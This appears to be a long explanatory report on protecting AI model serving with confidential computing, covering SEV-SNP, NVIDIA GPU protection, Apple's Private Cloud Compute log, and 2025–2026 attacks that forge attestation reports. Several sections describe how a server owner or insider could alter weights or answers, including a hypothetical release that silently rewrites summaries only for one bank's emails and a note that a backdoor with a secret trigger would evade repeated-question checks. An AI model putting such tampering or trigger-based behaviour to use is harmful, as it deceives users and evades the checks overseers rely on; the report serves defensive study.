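Once the weights are in the guest's memory, the host can't read them. But the hypervisor traditionally controls the guest's translation table, and the host could use that control to give the guest a wrong or outdated page. AMD's two earlier versions of the technology encrypted memory but had no defence against this.

SEV-SNP adds a second table, the Reverse Map Table, with an entry for every physical page. The entry records which guest owns the page, which guest page number it maps to, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks this entry whenever the guest uses a private page.

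Suppose the bank's virtual machine runs on an AMD server and its page 5 is in physical page 812, as in the earlier example. The administrator wants the guest's page 5 to map to physical page 900 instead.

| Step | Page 5 leads to | Entry for page 812 | Entry for page 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 812 | Bank, page 5, accepted | Free |
| He assigns page 900 to the bank | 812 | Bank, page 5, accepted | Bank, page 5, not accepted |
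| He changes the translation | 900 | Bank, page 5, accepted | Bank, page 5, not accepted |
| The guest reads page 5 | Access fails | Bank, page 5, accepted | Bank, page 5, not accepted |

The administrator can't mark page 900 as accepted, because only the guest can do that, and the processor clears the mark whenever the host changes an entry. The guest had already accepted page 5, so the failure means that the host has interfered, and the guest should shut down. If it accepted page 5 again, the administrator could switch between the two physical pages at will.

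He could also save the encrypted contents of page 812 and try to write them back after the guest has changed the page. The processor blocks this too, because the host can't write to a page that a guest owns. To get write access, he would have to take the page back, which clears the mark. On Intel's processors, the TDX module manages the translation table for private pages, and the host has to request changes through it.

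### Which GPU memory is encrypted

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, while Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be there in plain text for the GPU to use them.

NVIDIA's documents support Gu and colleagues for the H100 and apparently for the B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encryption of data entering and leaving the GPU. It mentions keys for "GPU memories" in passing but never says that the GPU encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. On the H100, this memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card has external memory chips, and for that card NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory.

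| Data | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Moving between GPUs | Plain text | Encrypted | One GPU per VM |
| In the GPU's memory | Plain text behind a firewall | Plain text behind a firewall | Encrypted |

An administrator who attacks only through software shouldn't gain anything from the unencrypted data in the B200's memory, because the firewall blocks access to it. A bigger difference is that the B200 encrypts the links between GPUs. If the bank spread its model over several H100s, someone who could tap those links could read or change intermediate results.

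### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, as do the three people who wrote the guide to AMD's technology. The company develops attestation software, so it benefits if customers think confidential computing adds little overhead. But the researchers tested carefully, running each workload with and without protection on the same server, disks and GPUs.

| Workload | GPUs | Lost throughput |
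|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | About 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |

The reported overhead is 1–3% for well-configured serving and 30–40% for poor configurations. For training on eight GPUs, it is 10–13%, measured as extra time per step. That range excludes one training run with 8-bit numbers, which took 24% longer.

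The large losses come mostly from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits a piece of work. In one test, the inference server vLLM submitted about 185 pieces for each round of tokens, for a total added delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per round rose by almost exactly that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of work once and submitting it as a single unit.

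SGLang lost 34–39% for a related reason. It normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next ones, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid removed the wait by moving the copying to a separate thread. In June 2026 this change wasn't yet standard in the common inference servers, so a company that installed one and turned on confidential mode could have lost a third of its capacity.

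When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software can't remove. This overhead is highest while the model reads the prompt, so long answers spread it over more tokens. The bank's refund assistant gives short answers, so if its model needed eight GPUs, the loss would probably be closer to 14% than to 3%. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this overhead.

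NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in its own tests with Qwen 3.5, but it sells the hardware. Neither company's figures show whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does, and they didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

### How much outsiders can inspect

Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM Research, studied how NVIDIA's protection works. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and the main CUDA software are closed, and there is no full public specification. The researchers had to piece the design together from patents, talks, a forum post and the behaviour of the open driver.

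In one test, researchers acted as a hostile host and read the entire register area of an H100, about 4.2 million positions. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether all of these are harmless, because NVIDIA doesn't document the registers.

They also examined six routes that data takes between the guest and the GPU. On one, the driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left the accompanying bookkeeping data open to reading and changes by the host, which might use this to repeat, reorder or drop commands. On another, the host could tamper with the signal to the driver that the GPU has finished wiping memory. The researchers reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA and didn't show that anyone could use them to change a model.

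The route that carries weights and programs to the GPU matters most for tampering. Gu and colleagues marked its security as unknown because closed-source CUDA software controls it. They could see that the software used encryption keys, but they had to infer how. They tested a single H100 with AMD processors, so some details may differ on the bank's B200s. Even so, the bank's trusted computing base includes a lot of NVIDIA code that outsiders can't read.

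### What the host can still do

The host can always stop the service by pausing the virtual machine, cutting its network connection or turning off the power, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not claim to prevent this. The host can also see when the guest is active and which memory pages it uses, and this may reveal something about the guest's work.

A confidential VM also doesn't fix bugs in the software inside it. If the bank ran an unpatched Triton server, an attacker could take it over with the same network requests that would work outside a confidential VM, and change the model's answers. A later attestation could still show the correct launch measurement. The host is well placed to look for such bugs because it supplies the guest's virtual disk and network card and can send malformed data through both. Researchers have also found flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP themselves, and an attacker with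 physical access to the server can sometimes forge the attestation.

The bank's own staff also remain a risk, because an employee with administrator access to the guest can edit the system prompt there, as somebody did with Grok's. NVIDIA's documentation also describes an arrangement for AI companies that run the host software themselves on a dedicated machine. The protection then keeps out the owner of the infrastructure, but the company still has to trust its own host administrators.

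### Proving which model produced an answer

Attestation shows only what the machine loaded, even if nobody attacks it. If the bank kept a careful model and a cheaper one in the same confidential VM, attestation wouldn't show which of them had answered a customer. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that can prove which model produced an answer, for small models.

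When the developer compiles the program, EVOLVE changes it so that nearly every instruction that writes to memory, and every function call whose destination is chosen while the program runs, goes through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. When a request names the careful model, the monitor stores the input and allows only that model's code to write to the output area. The monitor blocks any attempt by the cheaper model to write there and records a violation.

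The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the requested model started, whether it finished, whether all memory writes followed the rules and whether all function calls did. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and the flags into the TDX report, and the processor authenticates them together with the launch measurement. The customer or an auditor accepts the answer only if all four flags are good. This proves which model produced the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

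The monitor shares a virtual machine with the software it watches, so a mistake in its checks could let an attacker forge the flags. The researchers therefore proved mathematically that the functions performing these checks meet their specifications, but they didn't verify the whole monitor.

On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times. The largest delay was under 2 milliseconds because the models were tiny. The biggest was 29 megabytes, and all ran on the CPU.

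The bank can't use EVOLVE for its refund assistant yet. The monitor doesn't detect what a GPU writes to its own memory, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE doesn't support. Sending every memory write the kernel makes through the monitor would also be slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

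## Apple's public log of signed server software

Attestation can protect the bank's model from the server's owner, but the bank can still change its own software, and its customers have no way to find out. Apple has tried to address this problem in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models for iPhones, iPads and Macs when a task is too demanding for the device. Apple signs the server software and has to enter every release in a public log, because users' devices won't send requests to a server whose software isn't listed there.

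Apple built PCC mainly to keep requests private, even from its own staff. The design also limits tampering, because a program that secretly alters answers has to pass the same checks as one that secretly copies requests.

### What a server is allowed to run

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2024, describes servers that use Apple's own chips and run a reduced version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. When a server starts, secure boot allows only software signed by Apple to run. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, then loads the trust cache, a signed list of the only programs that may run on that server. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

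Admission control checks a container image once, and the programs inside can then start others. On a PCC server, every program must be on the list, and the system refuses to run code that a program has generated or received since it started. An attacker who hijacked the inference software therefore couldn't install their own program. They might still misuse the code already there, though Apple makes this harder by having the processor check for forged code addresses. They might also change the weights in memory, because the list covers only code.

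Model files on disk have the same protection as a Mac's read-only system volume. This protection stops the server from reading altered data, as dm-verity does in the bank's confidential VM.

Administrators can't log in to a PCC server, even during an outage, because Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools. Only logs and metrics in formats that Apple has reviewed beforehand can leave the machine. Apple can still change some of a server's behaviour without restarting it. Its security guide has a chapter on settings and downloaded files that can be changed this way, according to the 2026 table of contents reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

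### How the log binds Apple

Suppose a bank customer asks her iPhone to summarise an email, and the phone needs PCC for this.

1. Apple has already signed a software release and entered its measurement in the log.
2. A server running that release has produced an attestation, which ties the measurement to the server's public key.
3. A load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers. It doesn't know who the customer is, and a relay run by another company hides her internet address.
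4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and confirms that the measurement is in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

After the Grok incident in May 2025, xAI published its prompts, but users couldn't tell whether they were the ones in use. With PCC, the phone checks before every request that the server's code matches an entry in the public log. But Apple also writes the phone's software and could remove the check in an update, so it matters that outsiders can examine that software too. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the client software on iOS and macOS and found that it follows the published protocol, apart from some deviations in how it handles access tokens.

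The log is append-only, meaning that nobody can change or delete an old entry without detection. Suppose a toy log records three releases with the measurements 12, 5 and 20. Each new fingerprint is the remainder when twice the release's measurement plus the previous fingerprint is divided by 33. Starting from 0, the fingerprint becomes 24, then 1, then 8. If Apple later changed the 5 to a 6, the last two fingerprints would become 3 and 10, and anyone who had written down the 8 would notice. Real logs usually use a tree of digests, so a phone can confirm one entry among a million with about 20 digests.

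Apple runs the log itself, so it could in principle show researchers one version and some phones another. Researchers can detect this only by comparing what different devices received. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a Google design for analysing data from many phones, reduces the risk by using Sigstore's public log, which an independent non-profit runs. The paper treats the log's operator as a separate potential attacker, who would have to cooperate with Google to deceive users.

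### A secretly altered release

Suppose someone at Apple with the authority to get software signed alters the PCC release so that summaries of emails from the bank leave out the word "not", and "We can not refund you" becomes "We can refund you". The altered release has the measurement 21, and the insider wants it in use from 1 March.

| What the insider does | What phones do | Who could notice, and when |
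|---|---|---|
| Installs it without a log entry | Refuse to send requests | Apple's operators, soon, because the servers get no work |
| Logs it and installs it | Send requests as usual | Anyone watching the log sees a new number on 1 March; researchers can look inside by 30 May at the latest |
| Logs it and later deletes the entry | Send requests until the deletion | Anyone who kept the log's earlier fingerprint |
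| Shows the entry only to some phones | Those phones send requests | Anyone who compares their log with the public one |

The second option is the insider's best. The new number doesn't reveal tampering, because every legitimate update also produces a new number. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry or when relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders can tell that the software changed but not what changed in it.

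After Apple publishes the software, somebody still has to find the change, which might be a few instructions in an entire operating system. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple's programs come without symbols, the names that help a reader understand compiled code. A customer who compares a summary with the original email might well notice a problem before anyone inspecting the code finds the change.

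PCC makes it hard to target a victim by choosing which server handles her requests, but the altered program can select targets by the content of their email, which it reads to summarise. It can be written to act only on messages that mention the bank, so it behaves normally in any test without such a message.

The log stops an unlisted release but not a bad one that Apple has listed. To stop a bad release beforehand, a second person at Apple would have to approve it. The log can still deter an insider, because the entry is permanent and researchers may discover the change years later. Apple could strengthen the log by having phones wait until software had been public for two weeks before using servers that run it, but this would delay urgent security fixes.

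### A test with two approved programs

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examines Apple Reference Image, a service from September 2026 that certifies photographs as genuine. PCC receives the raw picture from the camera and turns it into a signed JPEG, so its software has to see the picture unencrypted. Husain and Nguyen built a small model of the system to show that a program listed in the public log can misbehave unnoticed.

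The researchers ran two servers on their own machine. Both processed photographs, but one kept nothing and the other stored a gradient, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights in training. The researchers listed both programs in a simulated log. The client accepted both servers and received identical JPEGs from them for all 27 photographs. When the researchers removed the gradient-storing program from the log, the client rejected the server running it.

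The stored gradient, about 50 kilobytes per photograph, was in effect a reduced copy of the picture. For a neuron in the first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the input multiplied by the gradient of the bias (a constant that the neuron adds). If the input is 2, 7 and 1 and the bias gradient is 3, the weight gradient is 6, 21 and 3, and dividing by 3 recovers the input. In the experiment, this method recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost exactly.

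The researchers approved both programs themselves, which partly determined the outcome, and they don't claim that Apple keeps such data. But the experiment shows that a client learns little from a successful check. The second program copied data without changing the output, and a listed program that changed the output would have passed the same check. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple restrict what the photo software can store or send, and let independent reviewers verify those restrictions.

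### What researchers can inspect and what they have found

Apple opened PCC to outside researchers in October 2024. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency, download the programs in a release and run them, with minor modifications, in a virtual machine. Researchers can alter and debug the software there, and Apple has published the source code of some key components. The company offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with any privileges the attacker chooses, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

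Models are harder to inspect. The virtual machine comes with demonstration models, and in its 2024 description Apple promised to log all code but did not mention weights. Even a digest of the weights would show only that they had changed. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, and concluded from the unchanged answers that Apple was still using the same model. This is a reasonable way to detect a new model, but it would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

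The researchers also couldn't confirm that Apple's published source code produces the programs in the log. That would require reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. PCC uses tokens to confirm that a device may use the service. The published code checks the signature on one kind of token, but the live servers still accepted a token of that kind after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros.

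An attacker would still have needed a second, valid token, so the missing check didn't give outsiders access. It also had nothing to do with the model. But a reader of the source code would have believed the check was active. The researchers found that it wasn't by testing the live service. They reported this and several other token problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks.

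A more serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685, became public in July 2026. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry (unrelated to Gan and Ghodsi's system of the same name), describes it as a path traversal, in which a manipulated file name leads a program outside the folder it should use. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that a faulty check during start-up let Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, write files with the highest privileges. He could then redirect data about AI requests to his own machine. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) calls this data telemetry, meaning operational records about the requests. None of these accounts mentions altered answers. The usual fix for a path traversal is to work out the file's final location before writing and reject anything outside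 the permitted folder.

The log doesn't reveal a flaw like this, because the vulnerable code is in a release that Apple signed and listed. It does let researchers search the exact software for flaws. AI tools should make that search faster, but they also produce many false reports. Ticong (2026) writes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple limited the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue. The limit raised concerns about delays to credible reports. Such delays would also keep a bad release in use longer.

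### Physical tampering

Apple's log can't show whether someone replaced a chip, so Apple also inspects the hardware. During manufacture, it lists each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it against independent records while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then gets the certificate that users' devices check for. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process.

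Apple assumes that a well-equipped attacker might still defeat the protections on a few servers. Such an attacker could change the answers those servers give, but couldn't easily direct a particular person's requests to them. An attacker who controlled one of 1,000 equally loaded servers would receive about one request in 1,000.

### The expansion to Google's data centres

At launch, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's own servers still handle other tasks.

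Press reports differ on whose models these are. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, describes the new Siri as running on a custom version of Google's Gemini. Clubic's *Apple a ses propres modèles d’IA, mais Google fournit la puissance* (2026) attributes five models to Apple and reports that the one in Google's cloud was trained on Gemini's outputs. Apple writes that it built its new models with the technology behind Gemini, which fits Clubic's account better. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's executives said that Siri doesn't use the systems that run models for Google's own customers.

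Like the bank's confidential VM, the Google servers use Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. They also use Google's Titan security chip. These barriers are meant to keep the host out, but Apple also counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies its publication rules to them. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose.

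Apple keeps a second append-only record, which lists all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so an attacker who compromises one vendor's security chip still has to defeat another's. Users have to trust more companies than in 2024, although Apple alone still approves the PCC software. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all programs and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

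The software has grown as well. The security guide's 2026 contents list includes image generation, speech, analysis of home security video and an agent that retains limited information between requests in a conversation. In 2024 Apple promised to delete a user's data as soon as the server returned its response. Researchers now have to examine much more code and check how the agent limits what it keeps. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early outside assessment, called the design "exceptional", but that judgement applied to the smaller system.

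### Similar services from Google and Meta

Google offers a comparable service called Private AI Compute. eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* explains that it runs on Google's own AI chips and uses attestation to connect users' devices to isolated servers. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review it from spring 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the architecture and then of selected components in more detail. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) lists a number of findings and acknowledges limited coverage of some components, including attestation and the log, but considers the coverage reasonable overall. NCC Group also published a 2025 report on WhatsApp's message summaries, which run on Meta's similar service, Private Processing. Such reviews give outsiders an expert's view of parts they may be unable to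 inspect. But a review covers the software as it was at the time, and the company can release a new version the next day, so users need a log to learn that the reviewed version is no longer in use.

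## How the owner of a host can forge the proof

The bank sends the key to its weights to a rented server because the server's processor has signed a report about the software it started. An iPhone trusts Apple's servers for the same reason. If a server's owner gets the key that signs these reports, he can sign one about software that isn't running. Since autumn 2025, researchers have forged such reports on both Intel and AMD processors.

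### What an attestation key is worth

Suppose the bank's approved start-up software has the measurement 17, and the processor's attestation key is 7, the private key from the earlier signature example. A server that loads this software signs 17 and gets 8. The bank's verifier cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 17, so it accepts the report.

Now suppose the owner loads altered software with the measurement 22. The processor would report 22, and the bank would refuse. But an owner who knows the signing key can write the report himself. He enters 17, signs it and sends the signature, 8, as an honest server would. A real report also contains the bank's random number and a key for the encrypted connection, but he can fill those in too.

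The bank then releases the key to its weights, and the owner can change the weights and serve the result to customers. The checks of the disk and the model files don't help, because the owner has left out the programs that would perform them. Asking for a new report every hour doesn't help either, because each new report will also be valid.

A customer who accepts reports from any genuine processor will also accept one signed with a key from a second-hand server in someone's home, so the forger doesn't need to work in a data centre.

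### TEE.fail

In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general term for hardware protection like Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It targets the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The conference summary *Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an observer record the passing data. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, which the owner already does.

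The processor encrypts the data on this connection, but the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Suppose a toy processor encrypts a number by adding its address and a secret 20. At address 5, it stores a 7 as 32 and a 4 as 29. An observer who sees 32, 29 and 32 there learns that the first and third numbers were equal. If he knows from the program that the first was 7, he knows the third was too. The processor's actual encryption is far harder to undo than this addition, but it reveals repeated values in the same way.

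Intel's proof depends on a key that Intel certifies for each processor, which is used to certify a second key that signs reports. When a protected Intel program used the processor's key, it looked up numbers in a table in an order that depended on that key. The researchers worked out the order, and thus the key, by matching encrypted values. They did this on a machine that had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", and could then sign reports for software on any computer.

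*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. According to the essay, one forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at the highest trust level.

On AMD's processors, the report-signing key isn't in main memory, so the interposer couldn't capture it. The researchers instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential VM. If the bank's server used such a key for its encrypted connection, the owner could probably impersonate the server after a genuine attestation. AMD's newest processors stop the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but a device on the memory connection can still read it.

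### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work outside any protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't need to steal a key from NVIDIA.

An owner who can forge the processor report can replace the program that checks the GPU for the bank with a fake that passes on a report from somebody else's GPU. The bank would believe its refund assistant was running on protected B200s, while the owner ran it on ordinary GPUs and changed any weight he liked.

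The applications in the demonstration included a front end for a language model, built with dstack, a tool for running containers in TDX. Networks that use such tools may let strangers with a valid attestation contribute servers. Those that do are the most exposed, because an attacker can join with a machine he owns. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response already had further admission rules or added them afterwards.

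### WireTap and Battering RAM

Before TEE.fail, two attacks from 2025 targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) describes both as attacks on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its older technology for protecting single programs. WireTap, from some of the same researchers as TEE.fail, read encrypted data and extracted attestation keys in much the same way, and took under 45 minutes.

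Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer made two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker could read and change protected data through the second address. This is a more direct way to alter a model than stealing a key, but it only works on the server that contains the interposer, whereas a stolen key also works on other computers.

### AMD's versioned keys

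In the first versions of AMD's technology, each chip had one fixed attestation key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then sign reports that falsely listed the newest firmware version. AMD expected attackers to find flaws in its firmware, so to limit the damage, it introduced a key with SEV-SNP that changes with the firmware version.

Each chip has a secret root number. The chip derives the secret for a given version by applying a hash function to the root repeatedly, with more repetitions for older versions. In a toy example, the hash function squares the number, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The root is 5 and the highest possible version is 4.

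| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (not yet released) | The root itself | 5 |
| 3 (current) | 5² = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25² = 625, remainder 31 | 31 |
| 1 (flawed) | 31² = 961, remainder 4 | 4 |

Someone who learns version 2's secret, 31, can square it to get version 1's. He can't work out version 3's, because the squares of 8, 14, 19 and 25 all leave the remainder 31 and he can't tell which of the four is right. (With a real hash function, he couldn't find even one candidate.) An attacker who exploits the flaw in version 1 therefore learns only its secret, 4. If the bank insists on version 3, it will reject every report he can sign. But someone who learns the root, 5, can calculate every secret in the table, including one for firmware that doesn't exist yet.

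AMD's real chain has 256 possible versions and repeats the process for several layers of firmware.

### BadFuse

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack, BadFuse, needs only software. Researchers had extracted the same secret in 2021, but they had to tamper with the chip's power supply.

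BadFuse builds on a flaw in early Milan firmware that let the researchers run their own code on the chip's secure processor. In 2021, AMD released fixed firmware with a higher version number. The attacker in the toy example had only the 4 to work with, but Shen and Qin found a way to work out the root secret itself. AMD keeps this secret in fuses, tiny permanent switches in the chip. It had blocked software from reading the fuses after start-up but not from changing them, and that was enough to reveal their contents.

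The owner of a Milan server can therefore sign a report for any firmware version, without opening the case. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't protect a customer, because the owner can forge a report for that version too. A former owner could also keep a copy of the secret and forge reports for the server after selling it. New firmware can't fix this, because the secret for every new version still comes from the same root.

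Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Zen 4 and Zen 5, the designs used in AMD's later server processors, also check a digest of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage. Shen and Qin recommend that future chips protect the fuses against changes to prevent the second stage.

AMD told Shen and Qin that one of its experts "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because BadFuse depends on the earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a notice from May about that flaw, adds that the first stage isn't possible on modern firmware. This is a weak defence because, as Shen and Qin point out, nothing stops an owner from reinstalling the old firmware, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the owner.

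### Other attacks of 2026

Several other attacks interfere with AMD's secure processor through the Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the parts of a chip. The host's software sets some of the network's routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed these routes so that the setup of the server's protection failed without the secure processor detecting it. The host could then read and change the guest's memory, and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* that the attack became public in April, needs no physical access and succeeded every time.

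Two related attacks followed from the same line of research. BreakFAST (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, *BREAKFAST*, 2026) tricks the secure processor into writing values that the hypervisor chose, and can forge a report or switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that sends the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. As a result, the Reverse Map Table, which should stop the host from remapping the bank's page 5, never gets its proper contents.

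These three attacks apparently trick the secure processor without extracting its root secret. So AMD can, in principle, fix them with new firmware, and the versioned keys let customers refuse servers that haven't installed it. This remedy doesn't work for a chip whose root secret has leaked.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found another way to alter a guest. It works when the operator leaves SMT enabled, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. *SKYFALL*, published in November, lets the host read data from a confidential VM but not change it.

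Intel's TDX is also vulnerable. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5, the newer type of memory, that makes the memory discard selected writes. If the guest replaces a 5 with a 7 and that write is discarded, the guest later reads the old 5, which decrypts without any error. The researchers used this to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. The device can also interfere with AMD guests. It runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install.

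| Attack | Access | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory connection | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Stolen SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Memory connection | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Changed data in SGX |
| TEE.fail | Memory connection | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Stolen Intel attestation keys; keys from AMD guests |
| BadFuse | Software | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version |
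| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | Software | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Forged reports; access to guests' memory |
| DDRop | Memory connection | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Disrupted guests; forged TDX reports |

A host can also leave the report genuine and change the guest afterwards. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs for the guest's kernel to run. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, an attack that used such programs to put the host's code into the kernel. The launch measurement didn't cover the tables, so it stayed correct. Intel's start-up software can measure the tables, but the bank then needs trustworthy expected values for them. The Ritual engineer found that Google's cloud published none.

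### Should physical attacks be out of scope?

Intel and AMD both exclude TEE.fail from the attacks they promise to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's position on physical attacks. In 2021, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against changed or outdated data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

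For a server in a large provider's data centre, this exclusion is fairly reasonable. An intruder would have to get past guards and biometric locks, install a device on a running server and return to collect the data. An administrator who works remotely can't do this. The vendors also announced the exclusion years before the attacks.

But the bank uses a confidential VM because it doesn't trust the server's owner, and the owner decides who enters the building. He can send in a technician with a $1,000 device. A well-known provider has a lot to lose from this, since one whistleblower could ruin its business. A small provider that rents out a few racks of GPUs has less to lose, and its customers can't see who opens the servers. The owner is the attacker who matters most to those customers, but the vendors have excluded him.

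The vendors can do more when firmware can help. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced fixes in August 2026 for a physical attack on several generations of EPYC processors, even though the attack fell outside AMD's threat model. But for TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover BadFuse or Fabricked, which need no physical access.

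### Tying a report to a known machine

Guards only help a customer who knows that they protect her server, and an ordinary attestation doesn't contain a location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on attacks that divert a customer's connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that the stronger methods fail only if a private key leaks, which would normally take a physical attack. Whether or not that is right, it helps a customer to know which machine she is connected to.

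Every modern server processor with this protection has a unique number, and the vendor's certificate ties the attestation key to it. Suppose the bank's provider has eight approved Intel processors, numbered 101 to 108. A forger with his own processor, number 250, can sign an otherwise valid report, but the bank rejects it because the certificate shows 250. He can't change the number without a new certificate from Intel.

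In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the servers signs a certificate for each processor number. The customer checks this certificate in addition to the normal attestation, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The design covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator. AMD already offers cloud providers an attestation key that shows which provider a report comes from, but it is hard for other organisations to get one.

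*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's proposed format for signed statements that name the owner of a particular machine. The statements have no built-in means of revocation, so they rely on an expiry date, which Intel's tool sets to five years by default. If a provider sold a server two years into that period, the old statement could remain valid for another three, still naming the provider as the owner. Bronk et al. recommend shorter periods.

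Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations, sends people to confirm where a server is. Their checks don't depend only on the owner's word, but they are slow to do for thousands of processors.

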